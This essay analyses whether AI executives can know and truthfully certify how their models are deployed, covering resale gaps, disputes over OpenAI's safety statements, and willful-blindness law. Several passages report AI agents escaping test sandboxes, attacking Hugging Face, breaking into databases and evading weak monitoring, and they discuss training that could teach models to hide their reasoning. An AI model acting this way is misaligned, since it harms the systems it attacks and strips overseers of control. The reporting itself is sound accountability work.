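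Two months later Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no way to shut them down once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour, gives the fullest account. The Pentagon uses a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, which assigns risk scores to prompts and records them. Anthropic can't access the scores or view the prompts. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were purely contractual, and it could not directly see whether the Pentagon kept to them.

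Much of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, so it is itself a kind of executive attestation. Anthropic had a motive to play down its access, because the Pentagon originally argued that the company might tamper with Claude during an operation. The government had a strong reason to contest the declaration, but it dropped the argument that Anthropic had a back door. That makes the declaration more credible than an anonymous remark to a reporter. The D.C. Circuit later upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), but the government's concession still counts as evidence.

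A company spokesperson said at the time that Anthropic worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. The Fox News source may have meant that Anthropic heard about military use from those partners. If so, its confidence depended on what they reported. Anthropic did know in general how the military used Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the uses. An executive with that knowledge could certify that the military has Claude and roughly what for, but not that no one used it for a forbidden purpose.

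### Downloadable models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy on their own machines without going through the developer's systems. In a 2024 paper, researchers, including some from Chinese military institutes, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, Meta's downloadable model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. This use became public because the researchers published their work, and a user who publishes nothing may never be discovered.

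A developer that chooses to release a model's weights can count downloads from its own site, but not the copies that people make afterwards. For technical reasons, it can't track any particular copy, and this is practically impossible to change after release.

### Use inside the company

Developers have the fullest records of how their own staff use their models, but they don't read all of those records. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced AI agents, which leaves some unmonitored. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

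Mistakes in training can also go unnoticed. Anthropic tries hard not to train its models on their own chain of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering), because this could teach them to hide their actual reasoning. In 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of training runs. An executive who had certified before then that the company avoided the practice would have been wrong, even though avoiding it was company policy.

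In other cases, someone inside the company saw the warning and dismissed it. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes marked the warnings as false alarms. An executive who read only the reviewers' conclusions would have thought the environments were better than they were. The confidential summaries required by SB 53 don't solve this problem, because they won't include logs that nobody has read.

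Outsiders sometimes find the record of what AI agents did before the developer does. In September 2026, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made about 18,000 public posts on a little-known German wiki. The agents had been using the site to share answers during a research task. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident.

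### Customers behind other customers

A developer can know which company pays the bill and still not know who is using the model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned from countries where it does not sell, such as China. It explained that some had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic can ask for ownership records, which exist in company registers and the customer's own files. Under US export-control rules, sellers are also expected to know something about their customers. But a customer can lie to hide its owners, and in that case the customer is responsible for what the developer doesn't know.

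Ordinary business creates the same gap without any deception. A software company builds a product on Claude, sells it to hospitals or law firms, and keeps the customer list. Under Anthropic's transitional terms, some of these products may offer zero data retention to their own business customers. Anthropic might not know who those customers are or what they asked.

Executives may also not know which version of a model a customer has. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude when it needed one adapted for government, and the model refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to fix it. A certificate issued before then that listed government customers and their models might have been wrong about the CDC.

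### Unavoidable ignorance and ignorance by agreement

Executives can't close some of these gaps, however hard they try. Anthropic can't read the prompts sent to Claude on a classified network, and Meta can't read those sent to a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. The executives could have avoided this only by deciding not to sell or publish the models.

With cloud resale and data retention, the developer could have had the record, or at least a way to look at it, but agreed to go without. In effect, Anthropic gave up this knowledge to get customers who would otherwise have stayed away. That can be a reasonable trade, and in the banks' case it protects other people's confidential information. Internal monitoring is different because the developer already has the logs and only needs the staff time and computing power to review them.

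If an executive has no way of learning about a certain kind of use, for whatever reason, she will sign the certificate whether or not it is happening, so her signature is no evidence either way. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, the chance of an undisclosed deployment would still be 20% after she signed.

The reason an executive doesn't know something does matter in judging her. The imaginary signer of 1 June did not know that the tests were connected to the internet. An executive who certifies that no Bedrock customer has misused Claude knows, or could learn from one page of the contract, that her company doesn't see what those customers do. If she still signs without qualification, she looks more like the reckless executive, who knew that nobody had checked, than the unlucky one with the tick-box.

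## How have AI developers' statements held up when checked?

Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's account of its own conduct against other evidence. Most public disputes over such accounts so far concern OpenAI, which may reflect how closely people watch the company as much as how it behaves.

### The joint safety board

By 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve powerful models before release. That year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

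In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times, and a Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft looked into the matter again and retracted the denial. Some of the search results had come from an early version of GPT-4, and the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The spokesman probably wasn't lying, since Microsoft had little to gain from a denial that its own records contradicted. But his denial was unqualified, and apparently nobody had checked it properly first.

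OpenAI's independent directors had not heard about the test from management either. In her book *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes a six-hour board meeting at which neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, mentioned it. An employee told one of the directors on the way out.

Hagey also reports that Altman assured the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. On the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, Toner said more generally that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to tell how well those processes worked. Toner is a first-hand witness, but she was also one of the four directors who fired Altman in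 November 2023, so she had a reason to defend that decision.

According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, didn't need to go through the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. Altman could have misunderstood a conversation, or heard it from somebody else in the department.

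Altman's critics relied on second-hand knowledge too. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had written the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that most of his evidence had come from Murati and conceded that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

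Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after Altman's firing, responded to Toner on the company's behalf. He said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or what he had told investors, customers or partners. That conclusion concerns the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether the safety board had approved three features or one. OpenAI published only a short summary of the review.

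The unapproved test in India is the best established of these episodes, because Microsoft eventually confirmed what it had denied. The account of the three features depends on documents that few people have seen. But if Hagey's account is right, the error was easy to expose, because a safety board's approval leaves a record that a director is entitled to request. Anyone without that right would have had to rely on Altman's assurance.

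### The missing risk tiers

Outsiders made the next accusation without inside access. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI commits in it to assess every new model in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each area, and each tier calls for different safeguards.

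*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had looked for these tiers and found none. By then, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, did not mention the tiers or include sections for the four areas. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

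OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that an older document, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the new document shows how its practices match particular legal requirements. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The omission matters because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July.

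Any reader can confirm that the system cards don't include the tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them. If it did, the dispute is only about what it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it departed from its own framework, and SB 53 allows a penalty for that even when the developer acted in good faith. OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" is compatible with either case. It is an opinion on a legal question, and the company could hold it sincerely and still be wrong.

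A narrower statement would have been more useful. An executive asked to certify that "we assigned this model a risk tier in all four areas before release" could check that in an afternoon, and would have trouble claiming afterwards not to have known.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. The maximum here is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does.

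### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases holding health information and, in another incident, gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. No court has yet tested these allegations.

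Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's public statements. The state's lawyers call several of the company's assurances misleading, and an executive could have believed some of them more easily than others.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | Evidence against it | Could an executive have sincerely believed it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI dates its own discovery of the attack to a warning from Hugging Face, days later | Only if she had not asked what staff were monitoring |
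| It monitored its models robustly | OpenAI later admitted gaps in how it monitored its agents | Perhaps, if nobody had passed on the researchers' concerns |
| Its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) were secure enough to stop a model breaking out | Agents broke out | Yes, until she heard of an earlier escape |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | The state alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards during experiments | Yes, since "appropriate" is a matter of judgement |

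The evidence on monitoring comes partly from OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. So somebody at OpenAI knew about a weakness in the monitoring. A trial might reveal whether that person's view reached whoever approved the public statements.

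The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could act destructively and deceptively, and that it kept testing "even in the face of evidence" that its safeguards couldn't contain them. They are less firm about whether OpenAI knew its agents were loose, alleging that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The difference matters because a manager who ignores a warning is probably reckless and may be willfully blind, while one who misses it may only be negligent.

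If OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, as its own account says, it can't have been hiding the attack before then. That would also mean the company was not watching its agents constantly, since an outsider had to tell it what they had been doing for days.

The state does not appear to have used SB 53's ban on false statements. The front page of the complaint cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Vinyas (2026) also doesn't list SB 53 among the legal grounds in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, and lists the Unfair Competition Law as the basis for the state's claim that OpenAI's safety statements were false or misleading.

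Bonta's office hasn't explained this choice, but there are plausible reasons. SB 53 covers statements about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about test environments concerned a lesser risk. SB 53 also has the good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove the company knew it was false. All five executives in the Claude tick-box example could lose under that test, including the one who had ordered a proper search.

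Vinyas puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation, so the state would need 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and give up any profits gained through unfair competition.

OpenAI's reported reply addressed fairness more than accuracy. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its own cases. These disclosures support his point about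 other labs, but they don't establish that OpenAI's statements about its monitoring are true.

### Eighty incidents

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the state's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about the number. It had begun voluntarily publishing reports of misaligned behaviour, and a partial list is false only if the company presents it as complete. The law may not have required it to report most of the 80, since California's incident rule covers loss of control that causes death or injury. "Lost control" may also be the state's wording rather than the company's. Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment", which could cover anything from a serious break-in to an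 agent posting on a website it should have left alone.

OpenAI disclosed more to an official with subpoena power than to readers of its public reports, though he still didn't get everything he wanted. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September. Bonta's lawyers now complain that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Vinyas argues that if the stonewalling allegation is true, it is hard to believe OpenAI made its public statements about the importance of transparency in good faith.

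Other states had already sued. Florida's Attorney General argued in June that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, which treats the company's ignorance as the offence. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Vinyas notes that most of these suits accuse OpenAI of hiding the incidents from ChatGPT's users, while California focuses on the owners of the systems the agents attacked. Some of the other states are asking for mandatory incident disclosure, or for outsiders to verify OpenAI's guardrails before it develops new models.

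### Questions under oath

Federal investigators may soon ask individual executives similar questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

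Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. These would let investigators compare what each company advertised with what its staff wrote to each other at the time. According to a single unnamed source cited by Curi, the agency also plans to compel top executives to testify about their products.

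If it happens, this testimony will differ from everything else in these disputes because an executive will be answering under oath. OpenAI's "confident" statement came from an unnamed spokesperson, and nobody swore to it. The executive can still say she doesn't know, but the investigator can then ask who does, what that person told her, and whether she ever asked.

### What the scorecards measure

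Researchers have also scored many AI developers against the same list of criteria. The companies' scores are low, but they mostly measure what the companies have disclosed or promised, and only indirectly whether their statements were true.

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

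Those 11 companies surely do something to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable assets. They scored zero because they had published nothing that the researchers could credit. The scores can also overstate a company's safeguards, since a company that describes excellent ones gets credit whether or not they work. OpenAI's top score is therefore consistent with California's allegations.

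At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitment, and Stelling and colleagues counted 12 published frameworks in 2025. This promise is easy to check, and a sizeable minority of the companies had not kept it.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, then examined what the 12 frameworks committed each company to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They were also applying a standard that SaferAI had helped to develop, and a different standard would have produced different scores. But this one wasn't wholly out of reach,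 since a company that copied the best practice already in use at its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Two of their results bear on who could sign an informed attestation. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and three others mentioned something close to it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many companies, then, had not committed in writing to having either an executive responsible for knowing about these risks or a team to check what that executive was told.

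Vague wording in the frameworks also makes false statements harder to catch. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An executive can truthfully certify that her company followed such a rule, whatever the company did. OpenAI's promise of a tier from one to three in four named areas was precise enough for the Midas Project, a small non-profit, to check. If watchdogs and prosecutors go after only the promises they can test, companies have a reason to make vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues did find that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

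The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, comes closest to the subject of deployment. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and with what effects. The gaps in cloud and military use suggest that executives also know least about this, but the index can't distinguish companies that withhold the information from those that don't have it.

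### Why there is no error rate

The disputes above can't show what share of developers' statements about themselves are false, and the scorecards weren't designed to measure it.

These statements are hard to assess, partly because few of the disputes over them have been resolved. Microsoft's denial about India is the only one that the company responsible has openly withdrawn. OpenAI stands by its claim to comply with SB 53, the California case has barely begun, and the accounts of what Altman told his board come largely from people who fell out with him.

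A larger problem is that the statements outsiders check may not be typical. Suppose AI developers make 1,000 checkable statements in a year, and outsiders investigate the 50 that look most doubtful and find that 10 are false. That is 20% of the statements checked, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 950 are all true, to 96%, if they are all false.

The true figure may not be well below 20%, even though the investigators started with the suspicious statements, because a statement looks suspicious only if some evidence against it has already leaked out. For example, Hugging Face noticed that somebody was attacking it, and an employee stopped a director after a board meeting. A false statement about a deployment that no outsider can see and that the executives themselves don't know about may raise no suspicion. To estimate the rate, somebody with access to the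 companies' records would have to check a random sample of statements.

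## When does the law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

An executive may not know about a deployment because she took care not to find out. American courts don't accept this as a defense to a charge of knowing wrongdoing. They call it willful blindness, deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. The doctrine applies only to executives who suspected the truth, so it covers fewer people than its name suggests.

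### The bank president who asked his cashier

An early case concerned Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, who certified four cheques from a firm of cotton traders as good in the winter of 1892–93. The cheques came to $95,641.95, and the firm's account was overdrawn. The cashier and all the staff under him knew about the overdraft, but Spurr's defence was that he did not. He said he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk each time, and they had told him that the money was there.

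In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a convicted bank officer because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jurors that the crime had to be wilful. The Court said jurors could presume a wrongful intent if an officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money is in the bank, or is "grossly indifferent" to his duty to find out. But an officer who had asked the right people and honestly relied on their answers would have a defence.

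### Jewell and the "high probability" test

The modern doctrine owes a lot to *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a Ninth Circuit drug case. Jewell had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to deliver the car. According to a federal agent, he admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in it. He had checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat, and when he found nothing he assumed the border officers wouldn't either. He had noticed an odd space in the trunk but didn't investigate it.

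The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals judges upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are "equally culpable", and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. They also worried that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defence.

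The Ninth Circuit took its definition from the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if she is "aware of a high probability" that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. The code gives no percentage. Its definition covers existing facts, not future results, so it fits a certificate that no partner is running a banned model better than a promise that none ever will. It also doesn't require the person to have avoided evidence, so an executive who signs a certificate she thinks is very probably false has knowledge in the code's sense even if nobody offered her proof.

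### Global-Tech and the lawyer nobody told

The Supreme Court added a second requirement in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, copied everything except the cosmetic features to supply an American competitor. Pentalpha worked from a fryer bought in Hong Kong, which had no US patent markings, and its chief executive knew that overseas models usually don't have them. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

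That letter was itself an attestation, apparently an honest one, by a professional who had searched for patents. It was worth very little because Pentalpha had withheld the fact most likely to lead him to the patent. The justices couldn't imagine any motive for withholding it except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that willful blindness was enough. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Recklessness and negligence don't qualify. The Court rejected the appeals court's test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too loose, but thought the evidence against Pentalpha met the stricter one.

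This was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. If a court read "knowingly" in the FRONTIER Act the same way, the bill's ban on false transparency reports would cover the executive who told her manager not to send the list of software, but not the one who signed despite knowing that nobody had checked.

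### Ebbers and the unread reports

Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive of the telecoms company WorldCom, told a jury in 2005 that he had never believed anything in its public filings was untrue. WorldCom had been hiding its falling profits, mainly by recording the fees it paid to use other companies' networks as investments instead of running costs. These entries totalled roughly $3.8 billion over five quarters. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, testified that he had warned Ebbers that the first of them "wasn't right", but Ebbers denied knowing about any of it.

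Ebbers also testified that he signed documents, including the annual reports, without reading them in full, and that he had thrown a budget report in the trash unread. The trial judge told the jurors they could treat conscious avoidance as knowledge. They convicted him on all nine counts, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The Second Circuit approved the instruction in *United States v. Ebbers* (2006), because a rational juror could conclude from his testimony that he had been trying not to know.

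The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors thought Ebbers had deliberately avoided learning about the fraud or had known about it and lied. If they believed Sullivan, Ebbers had known all along. The unread reports counted against Ebbers because he had other reasons to be suspicious, such as what he had heard at some of the meetings about network costs and read in the revenue reports. A chief executive who discards reports unread without suspecting anything is careless, which doesn't amount to conscious avoidance. Denials of this kind can succeed. Later in 2005, another jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, who said he had known nothing of his company's accounting fraud.

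### Is looking away the same as knowing?

Anthony Kennedy objected to the doctrine twice, as one of four dissenters in *Jewell* and as the only one in *Global-Tech*. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote in the Supreme Court case, and judges should not stretch a statute to cover people who merely seem as bad as those it names. He wasn't sure that they are as bad. He thought a lawyer's reasons for deliberately not finding out that his client is lying on the stand might affect whether he is as guilty as a lawyer who knowingly arranges the lie.

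He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary in Pentalpha's case, since jurors can often infer actual knowledge from how a defendant avoided the evidence. The *Jewell* majority had already answered a version of this argument. Many couriers can truthfully testify that they don't know what they are carrying, so if the law required positive knowledge, jurors could convict them only by misjudging their honesty or disregarding the law.

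The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch accepts that willful ignorance is not knowledge, but defends the doctrine that treats it as knowledge. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), he argues that this legal fiction is fair when willfully ignorant people are at least as culpable as they would have been if they had known. That depends on how badly they failed in a duty to inform themselves, so he considers the doctrine only partly justified as it stands. On his account, the doctrine seems to suit an executive who signs a certificate, because she has invited other people to rely on her and can usually order a search. The case would be weaker against an executive who stayed ignorant because she had agreed not to read a bank's privileged legal files.

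The other main objection is that jurors will convict people who were only careless. Glanville Williams, an English criminal law scholar whom the Ninth Circuit quoted, called the rule essential but "unstable", because judges tend to forget how narrow it is. Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The jury instruction in *Jewell* did not mention probability.

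Courts have since tightened the wording. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It rules out a finding of knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". This answers Kennedy's objection in principle, but jurors still have to infer what the defendant suspected months or years earlier, and they already know that the suspicion would have been right.

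### The False Claims Act and what the signer believed

Much of this argument does not arise under the False Claims Act, because the act defines "knowingly" to include recklessness. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court explained that a person is deliberately ignorant under the act if she is aware of a "substantial risk" that her statement is false and intentionally avoids checking.

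A substantial risk is a lower threshold than a high probability. An executive who sees a one in four chance that her certificate is false probably isn't willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, but she could well be reckless under this act. Anyone who avoids checking and then signs has also gone ahead despite the risk, so the government will rarely need to prove the avoidance separately. This makes the act well suited to cases over carelessly signed certificates, and the Justice Department has used it to win settlements over certificates about cybersecurity.

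The pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they billed government health programmes. According to the whistleblowers who sued, both chains gave many customers discounts but reported the higher prices. Safeway allegedly charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108. SuperValu executives had called their discount programme a "stealthy approach" in emails. An appeals court dismissed the cases anyway, because someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the full retail price.

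The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the test is what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims. The justices imagined a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds" after a police officer has told him that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. If the same officer later stops him for speeding, he can hardly argue that another driver might have thought 80 was allowed.

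Words such as "deployed" and "in use" are at least as vague as "usual and customary". Suppose an AI executive believes that a certificate to a government buyer requires her to disclose internal use, but she leaves it out. Under this ruling, her lawyers couldn't defend her by arguing afterwards that the words could be read more narrowly. She would have a good defence if she had honestly read them that way when she signed.

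A plaintiff who proves what the signer believed may still lose. When the SuperValu case returned to the trial court, a jury found in March 2025 that the company had knowingly submitted false claims but that they had cost the government nothing, so SuperValu won (Lindsay, Yoon and colleagues, *The Verdict Is In*, 2025). The judge refused a new trial (Bloomberg Law, *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case*, 2025). An appeal followed, in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in March 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.*, 2026).

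The 2023 ruling also bears on certificates of compliance. A plumber who tells a homeowner that his work complied with state law is making a claim about the pipes as well as the building code, and he may be liable for fraud if what he implies about the pipes is false. Likewise, an executive who certifies that every deployment followed the company's safety framework is making a claim about the deployments themselves, and may be liable if that claim is false.

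Under *Omnicare*, the 2015 case about opinions in securities filings, a company can be liable if its executives wrote "we believe we comply" without a proper inquiry, even if they suspected nothing. But investors who sue have to identify particular facts about the inquiry the company made or failed to make, and outsiders seldom have those facts.

### When no single employee knows

A company can have all the information needed to establish a fact without anyone having put it together. One employee at an AI developer may know that a former partner's access still works, while another knows that this access is to a model the developer has withdrawn. A third, who knows neither of these things, drafts the certificate stating that nobody outside the company is using that model.

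In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know in the course of their work. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals and didn't. The judges reasoned that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, and that a bank shouldn't be able to plead ignorance when one employee knew the rule and another knew about the withdrawals. They also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, so the decision didn't rest only on combining what different employees knew.

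Later courts have been wary of combining what different employees knew to show that a company knew something, especially where the law requires an intent to deceive. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected this approach for the False Claims Act, in a case about a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, that had certified it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge had allowed the jurors to use it. The appeals judges objected that the company could then be liable for a knowing falsehood even if every employee was innocent.

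Both courts' views have merit. Adding up what employees know gives a company a reason to connect its records before anyone signs. But no person held the combined belief, and a certificate can be false because nobody put the facts together, even at a company where everyone was trying to be honest. On the D.C. Circuit's view, what the three employees at the AI developer knew separately would not mean that the company knowingly lied. It might if one of them had suspected the whole truth and kept quiet.

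### Export control: knowing the customer

Export regulators apply the doctrine to sellers who avoid learning about their customers. The US Export Administration Regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. Unlike the Model Penal Code's definition, this one covers future circumstances. Officials can infer awareness from a person's willful avoidance of facts, so avoidance is evidence of knowledge rather than a separate requirement.

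The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these rules, also tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. For example, a company's sales staff should not discourage customers from discussing what they will do with a product. A policy of avoiding bad news won't protect the company and will usually make its position worse. BIS adds that if a company has no procedure for getting employees' suspicions to senior officials, regulators may regard that as self-blinding too.

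Under the guidance, an exporter can generally take the customer's word unless there is a warning sign or a specific rule. Much therefore depends on which warning signs the regulators list. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, added one for cloud companies that help certain foreign-owned customers train powerful models. In May 2025, the agency announced that it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements. But as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out, exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company is, so they can't safely ignore who owns a customer.

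Some export licence applications now require assurances that resemble an executive attestation. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its review of applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must confirm that the chips will not go to prohibited military users and describe how the recipient screens its own customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that if the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that prohibited users won't have remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. An independent laboratory certifies the technical capabilities of the chips in each shipment, but the assurances about how other people will use them, which are harder to verify, come from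 the applicant.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not mainly rely on certificates, but BIS could demand similar assurances from licence applicants, as it did in January.

### The cancelled log review

Suppose a partner company runs an AI developer's models for a federal agency. The agency pays only for approved versions, and the developer's chief executive certifies with each invoice that the partner is running nothing else. The partner is in fact running an unapproved experimental model. A week before one certificate is due, a manager tells the chief executive that this is probably happening, and she believes him. A review of the partner's logs scheduled for Monday would settle the question, but she cancels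 it to avoid finding out and signs the certificate.

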